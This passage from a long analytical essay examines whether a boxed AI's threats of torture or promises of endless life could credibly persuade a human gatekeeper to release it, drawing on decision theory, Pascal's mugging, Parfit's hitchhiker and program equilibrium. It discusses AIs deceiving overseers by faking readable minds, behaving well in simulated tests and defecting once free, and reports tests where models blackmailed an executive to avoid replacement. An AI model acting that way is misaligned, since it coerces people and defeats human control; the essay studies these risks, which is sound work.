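| 1 trillion years | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁴ |

If her credence in the threat falls exactly as fast as 1/*N*, the AI gains nothing by threatening longer torture. If it falls faster, a longer threat is weaker. If it falls more slowly, her expected suffering grows without limit, and some finite threat outweighs the danger to the world of releasing the AI.

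For moderate lengths, credence probably falls more slowly than 1/*N*. An AI that can keep someone alive and in pain for a thousand years can very likely do it for two thousand, so doubling the threat doesn't halve its plausibility. The energy available to any machine seems to be finite, which would rule out extreme lengths, but the gatekeeper cannot be certain of that. If she thinks there is 1 chance in a trillion that present physics is wrong in a way that allows torture without end, that part of her credence stays the same however large *N* becomes, and the product of the two eventually outweighs everything else.

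The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason for credence to fall as fast as 1/*N*. If one person's choice settles the fate of *N* others, only about one person in *N* is in that position, so before looking at any evidence, you should give yourself about a 1/*N* chance of being that person. Yudkowsky discussed the idea in 2013 as the "leverage penalty". It exactly cancels the growth of his mugger's threat, because the story becomes less likely in proportion to the number of victims.

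A large penalty requires an absurd amount of evidence before anyone may believe the story. It also stops protecting people as soon as there is some evidence. Suppose the mugger claims the power to kill 10¹⁰⁰ people and then tears open the sky to prove it, and that this sight is a trillion times likelier if he is telling the truth. The probability that he is telling the truth rises from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to only about 10⁻⁸⁸, so his victim should still be almost certain that he is lying. But the expected number of deaths is now 10⁻⁸⁸ × 10¹⁰⁰, or a trillion. The penalty no longer cancels the threat, and if she maximises expected utility, she should pay him.

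The penalty is also less convincing for a threat to torture one person for a long time, because the gatekeeper isn't one of *N* people. She could still argue for a penalty by treating her present hour as a random draw from her whole *N*-year life, including the part she hasn't lived yet, though it is far from obvious that she should. On that assumption, it would be a strange coincidence if she were now living through one of the few hours she spends deciding whether to release the AI.

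Another reply is that opposite threats cancel. Hájek and Jackson describe a version in which every possible mugger has a counterpart who gives the same reward to people who keep their wallets. Similarly, some being might torture the gatekeeper for destroying the world. If she finds this exactly as likely as the AI's own threat, the two together give her no reason to change her decision.

The two probabilities must balance exactly. Suppose her credence is 1 in a million for the AI's threat and 0.9999 in a million for the opposite one. The difference is only 1 in 10 billion, but if both threats are for 10²¹ years, refusing carries a hundred billion more expected years of torture than releasing the AI. The AI has made one threat and nobody has made the other, which is some evidence for the first. But an AI that threatens people with torture may be the kind that tortures whoever is in its power,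 including people who release it. She has no reason to expect these considerations to balance, and the longer the torture, the more it matters which is stronger.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

Lowering the probability doesn't help if the offer itself sets the probability. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, which Yudkowsky posted in 2009, you start with an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For a penny, you can increase the lifespan on offer from L years to 10^L years if you accept a chance of survival that is 99.9999% of what it was. You can then repeat the trade for free as often as you like.

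| Trades | Chance of survival | Years if you survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10^(10^10) |
| 1 | 79.99992% | 10^(10^(10^10)) |
| 2 | 79.99984% | 10^(10^(10^(10^10))) |
| 2.3 billion | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | A tower of about 2.3 billion tens |

The last row comes from solving 0.8 × 0.999999ⁿ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Each trade looks like an enormous gain for a negligible risk, but accepting them all makes death within the hour almost certain. The dealer will then restore your original 80% chance for another penny, which would leave you where you started but two cents poorer. Yudkowsky admits that the dilemma confuses him and that his intuitions get stranger the longer he thinks about it.

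He based it on an argument by Wei Dai against unbounded utility. Valuing each extra year less than the one before isn't enough to stop the trades. If utility grows only as the logarithm of lifespan, the first trade still raises the utility of surviving from 10¹⁰ to 10^(10^10). A ceiling on utility does stop them. On the scale *T* / (*T* + 200) used earlier for endless life, the utility of the original lifespan is already so close to 1 that no improvement could justify giving up even a millionth of the chance of getting it, so you should refuse the first trade.

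One reader replied that you should refuse at some arbitrary step, because human motives aren't consistent with each other. Another pointed out that if you had even 1 chance in a billion of killing yourself in every 10 billion years, you would almost certainly do so long before the end. To deliver these lifespans, the dealer must therefore make suicide impossible, which makes the prize the more dangerous kind of immortality.

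### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the problem doesn't depend on expected utility theory. In their version, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, and the chance that it works is below 1 in 10²¹.

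Every theory about the value of such gambles, they prove, must have at least one of three properties:

- **Timidity.** However strictly we define a "slight" drop in probability, there are a finite payoff *x* and a slight drop from *p* to *q*, with *q* still above zero, such that *x* with probability *p* is no worse than any finite payoff at all with probability *q*.
- **Recklessness.** For any finite payoff *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is a finite payoff *y* such that *y* with probability *p* is better than *x* for certain.
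- **Non-transitivity.** There are gambles A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight enough drop in probability. A finite number of these drops can reduce the probability from certainty to any *p* above zero. So a chain of gambles, each better than the one before, can start with *x* for certain and end with a huge payoff at probability *p*. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

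The same trilemma applies to suffering. A negatively reckless gatekeeper would accept the certainty of a thousand years of torture to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently longer torture. A negatively timid one would sometimes refuse a vast reduction in how long she might suffer because it slightly raised her chance of suffering at all. Under expected utility theory, recklessness means that utility is unbounded, above for good outcomes and below for bad ones.

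Timidity has consequences that are hard to accept. A timid theory might imply that a rescue scheme with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as one with a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number. But suppose the first scheme is changed in steps. Each step multiplies by ten the number of lives saved in the same 99% of the cases where the scheme works, and saves one life fewer in the other 1%. Each step seems obviously worthwhile. After 1,000 steps, the scheme has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody, so the timid theory implies that it is no better than the original.

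Beckstead and Thomas also object that timid theories make our choices depend on remote events. If the total value of everyone's lives has a ceiling, and enough good things have happened in distant galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add hardly any value. This objection has less force against a ceiling on what the gatekeeper's own years are worth to her, because events in distant galaxies don't add to those years. She could naturally accept a ceiling on the value of her own years without accepting one on the total value of everyone's lives, and that combination would favour refusing the offer.

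She would need a floor on how bad an outcome can be to resist the threat, and Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of floors. A floor also encourages desperate gambles. If *T* years of torture are worth −*T* / (*T* + 200), then 10,000 years come to −0.9804 and an eternity to −1. Someone facing 10,000 years for certain should then prefer a gamble with a 98% chance of eternal torture and a 2% chance of none. This preference is strange, but perhaps not absurd for someone who otherwise faces 10,000 years of agony.

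Another way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. But the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. Ten happy years may have a probability of one half, but each exact way those years could go has a tiny probability, so ignoring all of them would leave nothing to consider. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties, but it remains timid. According to Hájek and Jackson, Petra Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities are vulnerable to a series of bets that is sure to lose them money.

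The rule might not protect the gatekeeper anyway. People sensibly wear seat belts on short drives, where the risk of death is roughly 1 in 10 million, so any reasonable cut-off must be lower. The chance that a mugger has the magic powers he claims may well fall below it, but the chance that an AI capable of destroying the world will carry out its threat probably doesn't.

Some philosophers prefer recklessness to the alternatives. Hayden Wilkinson defended a nearly identical view in 2022 under the name "fanaticism", and Hájek and Jackson report that he finds its odd consequences easier to accept than those of rejecting it. One of his arguments is that people who reject it might have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt before they could choose between two gambles today, even though neither gamble affects ancient Egypt. That is a real problem, but recklessness has one at least as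 serious. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories conflict with plausible rules about when one gamble is clearly better than another. Reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite certainty, which brings back the problems of Pascal's wager. Jeffrey Russell concludes that the debate is unstable, because there are plausible principles on both sides.

Even a reckless gatekeeper needn't give in. Recklessness implies that, for any fixed probability, some payoff is large enough to justify the gamble, but the probability isn't fixed if her credence falls at least as fast as the threat grows. If she cares about other people, she must apply the same reasoning to humanity's future. Humanity might have a tiny chance of filling the galaxy with happy lives for billions of years, and release would destroy that chance. She would then be comparing two enormous payoffs,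 each multiplied by a probability she can barely estimate, and it would be rash to assume that releasing the AI has the higher expected value.

### Whether "eternal" makes the threat stronger

Threatening a gatekeeper with eternal torture can be less effective than threatening her with a thousand years of it, because she may think the eternal threat is less likely to come true. If her utility has the floor used above, a thousand years are worth −0.83 and an eternity −1, so the thousand-year threat is stronger if she thinks the eternal one is less than five sixths as likely to come true. If she discounts the future at 2% a year, everything after the first thousand years adds only about two billionths to the total, so making the threat eternal weakens it if she becomes even slightly more sceptical.

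The threat of eternal torture is most persuasive to a gatekeeper who counts every year equally, because any chance of endless torture then outweighs everything finite. But releasing the AI also risks endless torture. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI willing to make such a threat would torture her forever once it was free, and a 1 in a million chance that a successor would do so if she shut this one down. She should shut it down, and making the torture longer or more intense gives her no reason to change her mind. If the probabilities were reversed, she should release it. The AI therefore has to convince her that eternal torture is less likely if she releases it than if she shuts it down.

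## Whether a released AI would keep its promise

The gatekeeper has to release the AI before it can reward her, so premise O3 depends on what the AI will want once it is free. Suppose that freedom has a utility of 1,000 for the AI and that rewarding her would lower its utility by 1. As in the first section, her utilities are −100 for the loss of the world and 500 for endless life.

| | Gatekeeper | AI |
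|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 0 | 0 |
| She releases it and it pays | 400 | 999 |
| She releases it and it does not pay | −100 | 1,000 |

Backward induction starts with the AI, which chooses last. Once free, it gets 1,000 if it breaks its promise and 999 if it keeps it, so it breaks it. She foresees this and refuses to release it, because she would get −100 by releasing it and 0 by refusing. Both end up with 0, although a kept promise would have given her 400 and the AI 999. Making the reward easier to provide doesn't change the result. Even if keeping the promise reduced the AI's payoff by only a millionth of a unit, the AI would still do better by breaking it.

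This reasoning assumes that the AI doesn't mind breaking its word. Many people do mind, and keep promises even to strangers they will never meet again. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, explains this as an accident of evolution. A good reputation helps people make further deals, but natural selection could more easily produce a general distaste for cheating than a mind that keeps only the promises that affect its reputation. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would give an AI the same distaste. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals if developers train them to talk like honourable people, but they expect the habit to fail in a far more intelligent successor, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at the age of four.

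Nobody can yet test whether a released AI would keep its promise, so any answer is a forecast. But the gatekeeper would be relying on the honour of an AI that has offered to trade everyone else's life for its freedom.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A promise that nobody can enforce may still be worth keeping if the other party can predict whether the promiser will keep it. The standard example comes from Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she can tell from his face, with 99% accuracy, whether he is lying. Being left behind would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

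Under causal decision theory, he should not pay once he reaches the city, because paying can no longer affect whether the driver rescues him. The same is true under evidential decision theory, because he already knows he is safe, and learning that he will pay would tell him only that he will be $1,000 poorer. If he can foresee that he will reason like this, he can't honestly promise to pay, and she will probably leave him to die.

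Functional decision theory tells him to pay. The driver in effect predicted how he would decide in the city, so he should choose as if he were also settling what she saw in his face. If we count death as 0, the expected values are:

- Pay: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010
- Do not pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Adams explains in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989) that Parfit thought people are often worse off if they are disposed never to deny themselves anything. The hitchhiker is an extreme case, since that disposition would kill him.

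The AI is in the hitchhiker's position and the gatekeeper is in the driver's, with the AI promising her endless life in return for its release. An AI that follows causal or evidential decision theory won't keep its promise once it is out. While still in the box, however, it would rewrite itself so that it had to keep the promise, if that would persuade her to release it. An AI that follows functional decision theory needs no rewriting, but it too will keep its promise only if her decision depends on whether it would. Under all three theories, then, the promise is worth something only if she can tell whether the AI would keep it.

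How well she has to do this depends on the price. Let *a* be the chance that she releases the AI if it would pay, and *b* the chance that she releases it if it would not. If paying costs a fraction *c* of what freedom is worth to the AI, functional theory tells it to pay when

*a*(1 − *c*) > *b*, which means that *c* < 1 − *b*/*a*

| How well she reads the AI | *a* | *b* | Largest share it should pay |
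|---|---|---|---|
| As well as Parfit's driver | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Fairly badly | 60% | 40% | 33% |
| Hardly at all | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.4% |
| She guesses | 50% | 50% | Nothing |

### Why a guess is not enough

Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, thinks humans are in the last row. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), he imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and offers half the universe to the person who holds the key to its box. He expects that such an AI would actually manipulate its way out, but he sets that aside for the sake of argument.

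The person examines the AI's code, understands some of it and estimates a 50% chance that the AI will keep its promise. That is worth a quarter of the universe in expectation, which sounds better than anything she can hope for from the next AI, so she lets it out. But she would have released any AI that looked the same to her, including those that would cheat. Once free, the AI can see that cheating would not have kept it in the box, and it can take everything.

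An AI that would keep its promise has a reason to make its mind readable to the person deciding whether to release it. Soares accepts this, but points out that the AI has an even stronger reason to make its mind only seem readable. It could keep a few parts that only a cleverer reader would understand, then honour its deals with that reader and cheat her. *If Anyone Builds It* compares such an AI to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics and sells broken cars to everyone else. A customer learns nothing from being told that the car works, because every dealer says that.

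Soares accepts that people are probably at least a little better than chance at picking out trustworthy AIs, but thinks that chance is the wrong comparison. A customs officer may catch more smugglers than he would by stopping cars at random, and still wave one particular car through without opening the boot. The driver of that car knows that an empty boot would have made no difference to whether he got through. In the same way, what matters to this AI is whether the gatekeeper would have kept it confined if the same code had been going to cheat her.

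Soares also argues that anyone who could read an AI well enough to bargain with it would not need to, because she could use the same skill to build an AI that does good things unconditionally, presumably including one that lengthens lives without destroying the world. This is less certain than the rest of his argument, because checking that an AI will keep one person alive sounds easier than checking that it will be good for everyone. But she would have to check this for whatever the AI turns itself into over the following centuries, and also check what it means by the promise. An AI whose idea of a happy person differs slightly from hers could keep its promise literally and still give her something like the oyster's life, or worse.

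### Whether the reward is too cheap to withhold

Half the universe is a lot to give up, but the gatekeeper wants something for only one person. Suppose she needs 10 kilowatts to live in comfort. The sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so an AI that ran on the sun's energy would give her one part in 4 × 10²² of its supply. By the inequality above, the AI should keep its promise if doing so made her even that slightly more likely to release it.

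Soares considers a similar objection about a single star system, which is about one part in 4 × 10²², or 2⁷⁵, of everything the AI could reach. To justify keeping that star system, the AI would need about as much evidence that the human was guessing as it would get from 75 independent coin tosses. He thinks a superintelligence could collect that much by scanning brains or by noticing that the human had looked at the wrong part of the code. Our gatekeeper's 10 kilowatts are about the same fraction of a star's output, so an AI that controlled everything it could reach would need about 150 coin tosses' worth of evidence to justify keeping them.

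Soares calls this a guess, and it is a bold one, because independent evidence is hard to find and one mistaken assumption about how the gatekeeper decided could undermine all of it at once. But an AI that took such small chances seriously would have to consider others too. For example, it might be in a simulation whose makers will reward it for being kind to humans. Soares replies that they could just as well reward it for building giant gold obelisks. As with Pascal's wager, a tiny probability in favour of keeping the promise gives the AI little reason to do so until it has weighed all the competing tiny probabilities.

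The gatekeeper would have more reason to hope if the AI were slightly fond of her, or of keeping its word. A slight fondness could be enough, because keeping her alive would take so little of its resources. But an AI that destroys the world has already chosen not to keep everyone alive, which would also take little. Supplying all 8 billion people with 10 kilowatts each would take 8 × 10¹³ watts, or about one part in 5 trillion of the sun's output. If the AI won't use that much for everyone, she has little reason to think it would use anything for her. She could answer that it might destroy humanity because people are a danger to it, for instance because they could build a rival AI, and that she alone would be no danger. That is possible, but she would then be relying on a theory about the AI's motives that it has every reason to encourage.

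Keeping the promise forever would also take more energy than it might seem. An AI with many stars could keep the person who released it comfortable for a trillion years using a tiny fraction of its energy, but providing her with 10 kilowatts forever would eventually use up any finite store. If the AI's store is finite, it will one day have to choose between her and its other goals.

### Reputation and enforcement

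People who cannot read each other's minds can still trade by relying on reputation or on someone who can punish cheats. Either would make the AI's promise more credible, which would help both the AI and the person deciding whether to release it. But that person may have reasons not to inspect the AI's commitment to a threat.

Reputation gives people a reason to keep promises when they expect to deal with each other again. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can do well by cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move, because anyone who cheats her loses her cooperation in the next round. If both know that there will be exactly ten rounds, though, neither can be punished for cheating in the tenth. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of European colonists who broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes were too weak to resist. Some colonists kept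 their treaties, and some rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously, so power doesn't always lead to betrayal. But the AI's release ends its last round with humanity, so it would lose no future cooperation by breaking its promise.

The AI might still want a good reputation among aliens, but Soares doubts that many of them would refuse to trade with it merely because it had once cheated someone who could not read its mind. Aliens who could read its mind would not need its record to judge it, and the others would have trouble finding out about a private promise to one woman on a destroyed planet.

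Enforcing the AI's promise requires a third party that will still exist after the release and that the AI cannot overpower. The deposit in the first section's example worked because the seller couldn't take it back. A court couldn't help if the world had ended, and even if the world survived, *Law-Following AI 3* warns that AIs with incentives to break the law make promises about the period after their arrival harder to believe. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses a better candidate, a much more powerful system that several AIs build together to judge whether each of them means what it promises. A gatekeeper with such an arbitrator on her side could trust its verdict, but she would have little need of the confined AI because the arbitrator would be more capable. If the confined AI offers to design the safeguards itself, it can build in a way to get around them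 later.

### Program equilibrium and readable code

Unlike a person, a computer program can let others read exactly how it will decide. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) studies games in which each of two players submits a program to play for her, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only her own program.

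Take the twins' dilemma from the first section, in which mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection $1,000. Both submit this program:

- If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The texts match, so both programs cooperate. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the switcher gets at most $1,000. Neither player has a reason to switch, even though they meet only once and nobody enforces cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that, more generally, the same method can sustain any outcome that gives every player at least as much as the others could limit her to.

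Matching texts is a fragile test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program ends the cooperation, even though the comment doesn't change how the program plays. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, so programs that act alike are treated alike. Another solution is a program that defects unless it can prove, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), earlier researchers showed that two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

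The gatekeeper could follow a similar rule: release the AI only if she can prove that it will keep its promise. Under the payoffs at the start of this section, an AI that will keep its promise then gets 999, and one that won't gets 0. O3 is therefore possible. If she could apply the rule, and the AI knew that she could, the promise would be credible.

She can't apply it to today's neural networks. If she has the file of a network's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, she can read every number, confirm that nobody has altered the file, and run copies to see how they respond to particular inputs. But she can't work out from the numbers how the network will act in a situation she can't reproduce. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares this to a worm with only 302 neurons, whose wiring researchers have mapped but whose workings they still mostly don't understand.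 Once free, the AI may also rewrite or replace the network she examined.

She might try running a copy in a simulated world, letting it believe it is free, and seeing whether it keeps its promise. Soares thinks a superintelligence would be able to tell the difference. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, and a simulation would have to fake things like how a real stock market responds to very clever trades. An AI that waited for signs that it was in the real world would keep its promise in every test and break it once it was actually released.

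Partial knowledge may still be worth something. Duclaux and colleagues also model players who know only roughly which program they face, as when someone can question an AI but can't look inside it. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, the more information the programs had about each other, the more cooperation an equilibrium could sustain. That fits the table above, where even a small difference between *a* and *b* makes a small payment worthwhile. But their programs didn't hide anything from their readers the way Soares expects an AI to.

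### When humans make the promise

Since 2025, several researchers have worked on the opposite problem, which is how humans could make promises that an AI would believe. They want to pay AIs with goals of their own to admit to those goals, stop sabotaging research and report security holes. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research thinks an AI doesn't need inner experiences for such deals to work, as long as it responds to incentives.

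Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes such deals with AIs that have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The company would give money to a foundation whose trustees have a duty to further the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Because an AI can't sue anyone, *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) suggests that the company sign contracts with several people the AI trusts. They could sue the company if it didn't pay, and each would promise the AI to spend the money as the AI asked. The law would not enforce that promise, so the AI would have to rely on their character.

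The AI also has reason to doubt the company, which controls most of what it sees and could invent the contract, the trustees and the foundation. One commenter on the proposal replied that a video call with a well-known person would be harder to fake than an email from one. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes that companies commit to rules that would let models trust an honest offer. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* records the worry that no company can be sure it will have the power to keep its promise when the time comes. Partly for such reasons, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and check in the near future.

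Most of these devices would not help a gatekeeper to trust a confined AI.

| Device | A company's promise to an AI | A confined AI's promise to the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and escrow | Courts can make the company pay | No court could control the AI after its release |
| Track record | The company wants later AIs to accept its offers | The AI may never need to bargain with humans again |
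| Trusted people | The AI can read about how they have behaved | Nobody has seen how this AI behaves when it is free |
| Reading the promiser's mind | Nobody can read the managers' minds | Possible in principle, but beyond present methods |

The first three work for the company because, after the AI has done its part, the company still has courts above it, staff who may object and other AIs to deal with. The released AI has none of these. Redwood Research's proposal depends on the same difference, so it leaves out AIs that could take over. It predicts that a powerful AI that always wants more resources would ignore the offer and try to seize everything.

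These deals also differ in that the AI does its part first and the humans do theirs afterwards. A confined AI could do the same by telling the gatekeeper how to stop ageing before she decides whether to release it. If doctors could test the treatment and show that it was safe, she would not have to trust the AI at all. But once she had the treatment, she would have no reason to destroy the world for it, and an AI that can reason backwards will see this and insist on being let out first.

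## What makes a threat credible

According to premise T2, the AI, or another AI acting for it, would punish a gatekeeper who refuses to release it. An AI acting alone would do so only if, after she refused, it still had a reason to punish her and a way to reach her. For the threat to work, she must also expect all this before she decides.

### Threats, warnings and offers

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) shaped most later philosophical work on threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of his conditions. One person coerces another out of doing something if and only if:

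- he aims to stop her from doing it;
- he tells her that if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it worse for her than not doing it;
- she finds this credible;
- she doesn't do it, partly to make that consequence less likely.

Credibility is part of the definition, so an AI whose threat the gatekeeper doesn't believe has only tried to coerce her.

Applying these conditions requires telling threats from offers, which have the same form. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. By the usual test, a proposal is a threat if the half the hearer likes less is worse than a baseline, meaning how things would otherwise go for her. A robber is making a threat because people who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, while a travel agent is making an offer because people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't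 get one. Philosophers call a mixture of the two, such as bliss for releasing the AI and torment for refusing, a "throffer". This one counts as a threat because torment is worse than the gatekeeper's ordinary life.

The baseline is hard to choose. Nozick described it as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to spare him in return for some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick used whichever baseline the hearer would prefer, which makes it a threat. By the same test, an AI that tortures everyone it can reach is making a threat when it proposes to spare the gatekeeper if she releases it.

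Other philosophers set the baseline differently. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, presents Harry Frankfurt's objection that the normal course of events is too unstable to serve as the baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead asks how things would go without the proposer's involvement. David Zimmerman argued that even an offer can be coercive if the proposer has blocked the alternatives, like an employer who stops people from leaving an island and then offers them work for very little pay. An AI would be doing much the same if it had misled medical researchers about ageing and then offered the gatekeeper endless life.

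Alan Wertheimer's account of coercion matters most for whether the gatekeeper may release the AI. On his view, a threat coerces someone only if it would leave her worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but it may still be reasonable for her to refuse to commit murder. If so, a gatekeeper who lets 8 billion people die to escape torture may not be able to claim coercion as an excuse, however frightened she was.

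Like a threat, a warning tells someone that an act will have bad consequences, but the speaker isn't arranging those consequences to change her mind. If the AI claims that a rival laboratory's AI will torture her unless she lets this one out to stop it, she needs to find out whether that is true. With a threat, she also has to ask why the AI would carry it out. Schelling's devices, described below, are all meant to remove that second question. An AI that has bound itself to punish her can truthfully say that it no longer has a choice, which sounds like a warning. It is still a threat, because the AI gave up the choice in order to make her comply.

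### The punishment game

Suppose, on a new scale, that the gatekeeper loses 10 if she releases the AI and 100 if it punishes her. The AI gains 10 from being free and would lose 1 in effort and resources by punishing her.

| | Gatekeeper | AI |
|---|---|---|
| She releases it | −10 | 10 |
| She refuses and it does not punish her | 0 | 0 |
| She refuses and it punishes her | −100 | −1 |

The AI moves last. Once she has refused, it gets −1 if it punishes her and 0 if it doesn't, so it leaves her alone. She foresees this and refuses. The AI would like her to believe that it will punish her, but by the time it could, she has already decided.

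The promise in the previous section failed for a similar reason, but a threat, unlike a promise, has to be carried out only when it doesn't work. An AI that was certain the gatekeeper would give in could therefore threaten her with any punishment. If it is less certain, it has to consider what it would lose by punishing her. Let *y* be the chance that she yields to an AI that has bound itself to punish refusal. Binding itself is then worth 10*y* − (1 − *y*) to the AI, which is positive when *y* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. If the AI would lose 10 by punishing her instead of 1, as it might if the torture used up energy for ever, *y* has to be more than 50%.

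Now let *q* be the probability that the AI has made a binding commitment to punish her. Refusing has an expected utility of −100*q*, and releasing the AI gives her −10. She does better by yielding only if

100*q* > 10, which means that *q* > 10%

The 10% is her loss from release divided by her loss from punishment, so anything that makes release worse raises the percentage. Suppose her own death would be a further loss of 30.

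| Chance that release kills her | Her expected loss from release | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 25 | 25% |
| Certain | 40 | 40% |

If the torture were ten times as bad, the break-even values would fall to 1%, 2.5% and 4%, although she might also find the threat harder to believe. If she cares so much about other people that she counts release as a loss of more than 100, T1 is false and she should refuse even if she is certain the AI will punish her.

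A commitment is also worthless if the AI never gets the chance to act on it. Let *e* be the probability that it escapes some other way after she refuses, and *c* the probability that it has bound itself to punish her if it escapes. An escape loses her 10, the same as releasing it would, or a total of 100 if it also tortures her. Refusing therefore has an expected value of −*e*(10 + 90*c*), and she should yield only if *e*(10 + 90*c*) > 10.

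| Chance that it escapes anyway | How sure she must be of its commitment |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | Certainty is not enough |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

Shutting the AI down reduces *e* almost to zero, unless someone restores it from a backup.

Her decision also depends on the chance *s* that the AI would torture her even after she released it. Yielding is then worth −10 − 90*s*, and the break-even *q* rises to 10% + 0.9*s*. In the game above, *s* is zero because the AI is better off leaving her alone once it is free. It might not be zero for an AI that enjoys cruelty. Torture by such an AI would be easy to believe in, like the slave owner's daily beatings, but its promise to spare her would be hard to believe.

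### Threats that cost nothing to carry out

The AI in the game backs down only because punishing her would leave it worse off. Some threats would not leave the AI worse off if it carried them out. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 AI models as email agents in fictional companies. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) recounts that, in 79% to 96% of runs, five leading models tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them, typically by threatening to reveal his affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone on this test. However, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real agent that published an attack on a software maintainer to make him accept its code.

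These models needed no commitment device to make their threats credible. Revealing an affair takes one email, and a model facing deletion at five o'clock has no later plans that sending it could disrupt. The email might even have delayed the replacement by discrediting the executive. A threat of endless torture is harder to believe, because carrying it out would use up resources forever and could not undo the gatekeeper's refusal.

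The tests are also weak evidence about how a strategic AI would reason. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail largely to gaps in safety training. They suggest that Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in fiction.

### Schelling's devices

An AI that would rather not carry out its threat needs a way to make sure it will. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) showed in *An Essay on Bargaining* how people can gain by giving up some of their own freedom. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

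The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer can't get out of it. Schelling points out that the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to cancel it. A confined AI would have trouble meeting either condition.

One way to make a threat credible is to automate it, so that whoever made the threat no longer decides whether to carry it out. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of a Soviet nuclear control system that sensor readings alone could apparently trigger. Simple machines are better at carrying out threats than at keeping promises, because an enemy can understand them and destruction requires little judgement. They also make mistakes, and unusual weather has nearly set off nuclear launches. But an AI that can only talk cannot build such a machine outside its box. It would have to persuade someone to build it, and if that person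 were the gatekeeper, the AI might do better to ask for its release. It could perhaps write a program inside the box that starts when the gatekeeper refuses to release it, but she could stop the program by switching off the computer.

Another way to make a threat credible is to delegate the punishment to someone who will want to carry it out. In Schelling's example, a driver who threatens to sue over a minor accident may well be bluffing, but an insurance company has to follow through to protect its reputation in later cases. A confined AI could look for a human accomplice, such as an admirer who has promised to attack the gatekeeper if she refuses to release it. That would be a real danger to her, but no human could torture her for ever. Her employers could also warn the police, or pay the accomplice to change his mind. The AI couldn't hold him to his promise in court, because courts don't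 enforce promises to commit crimes.

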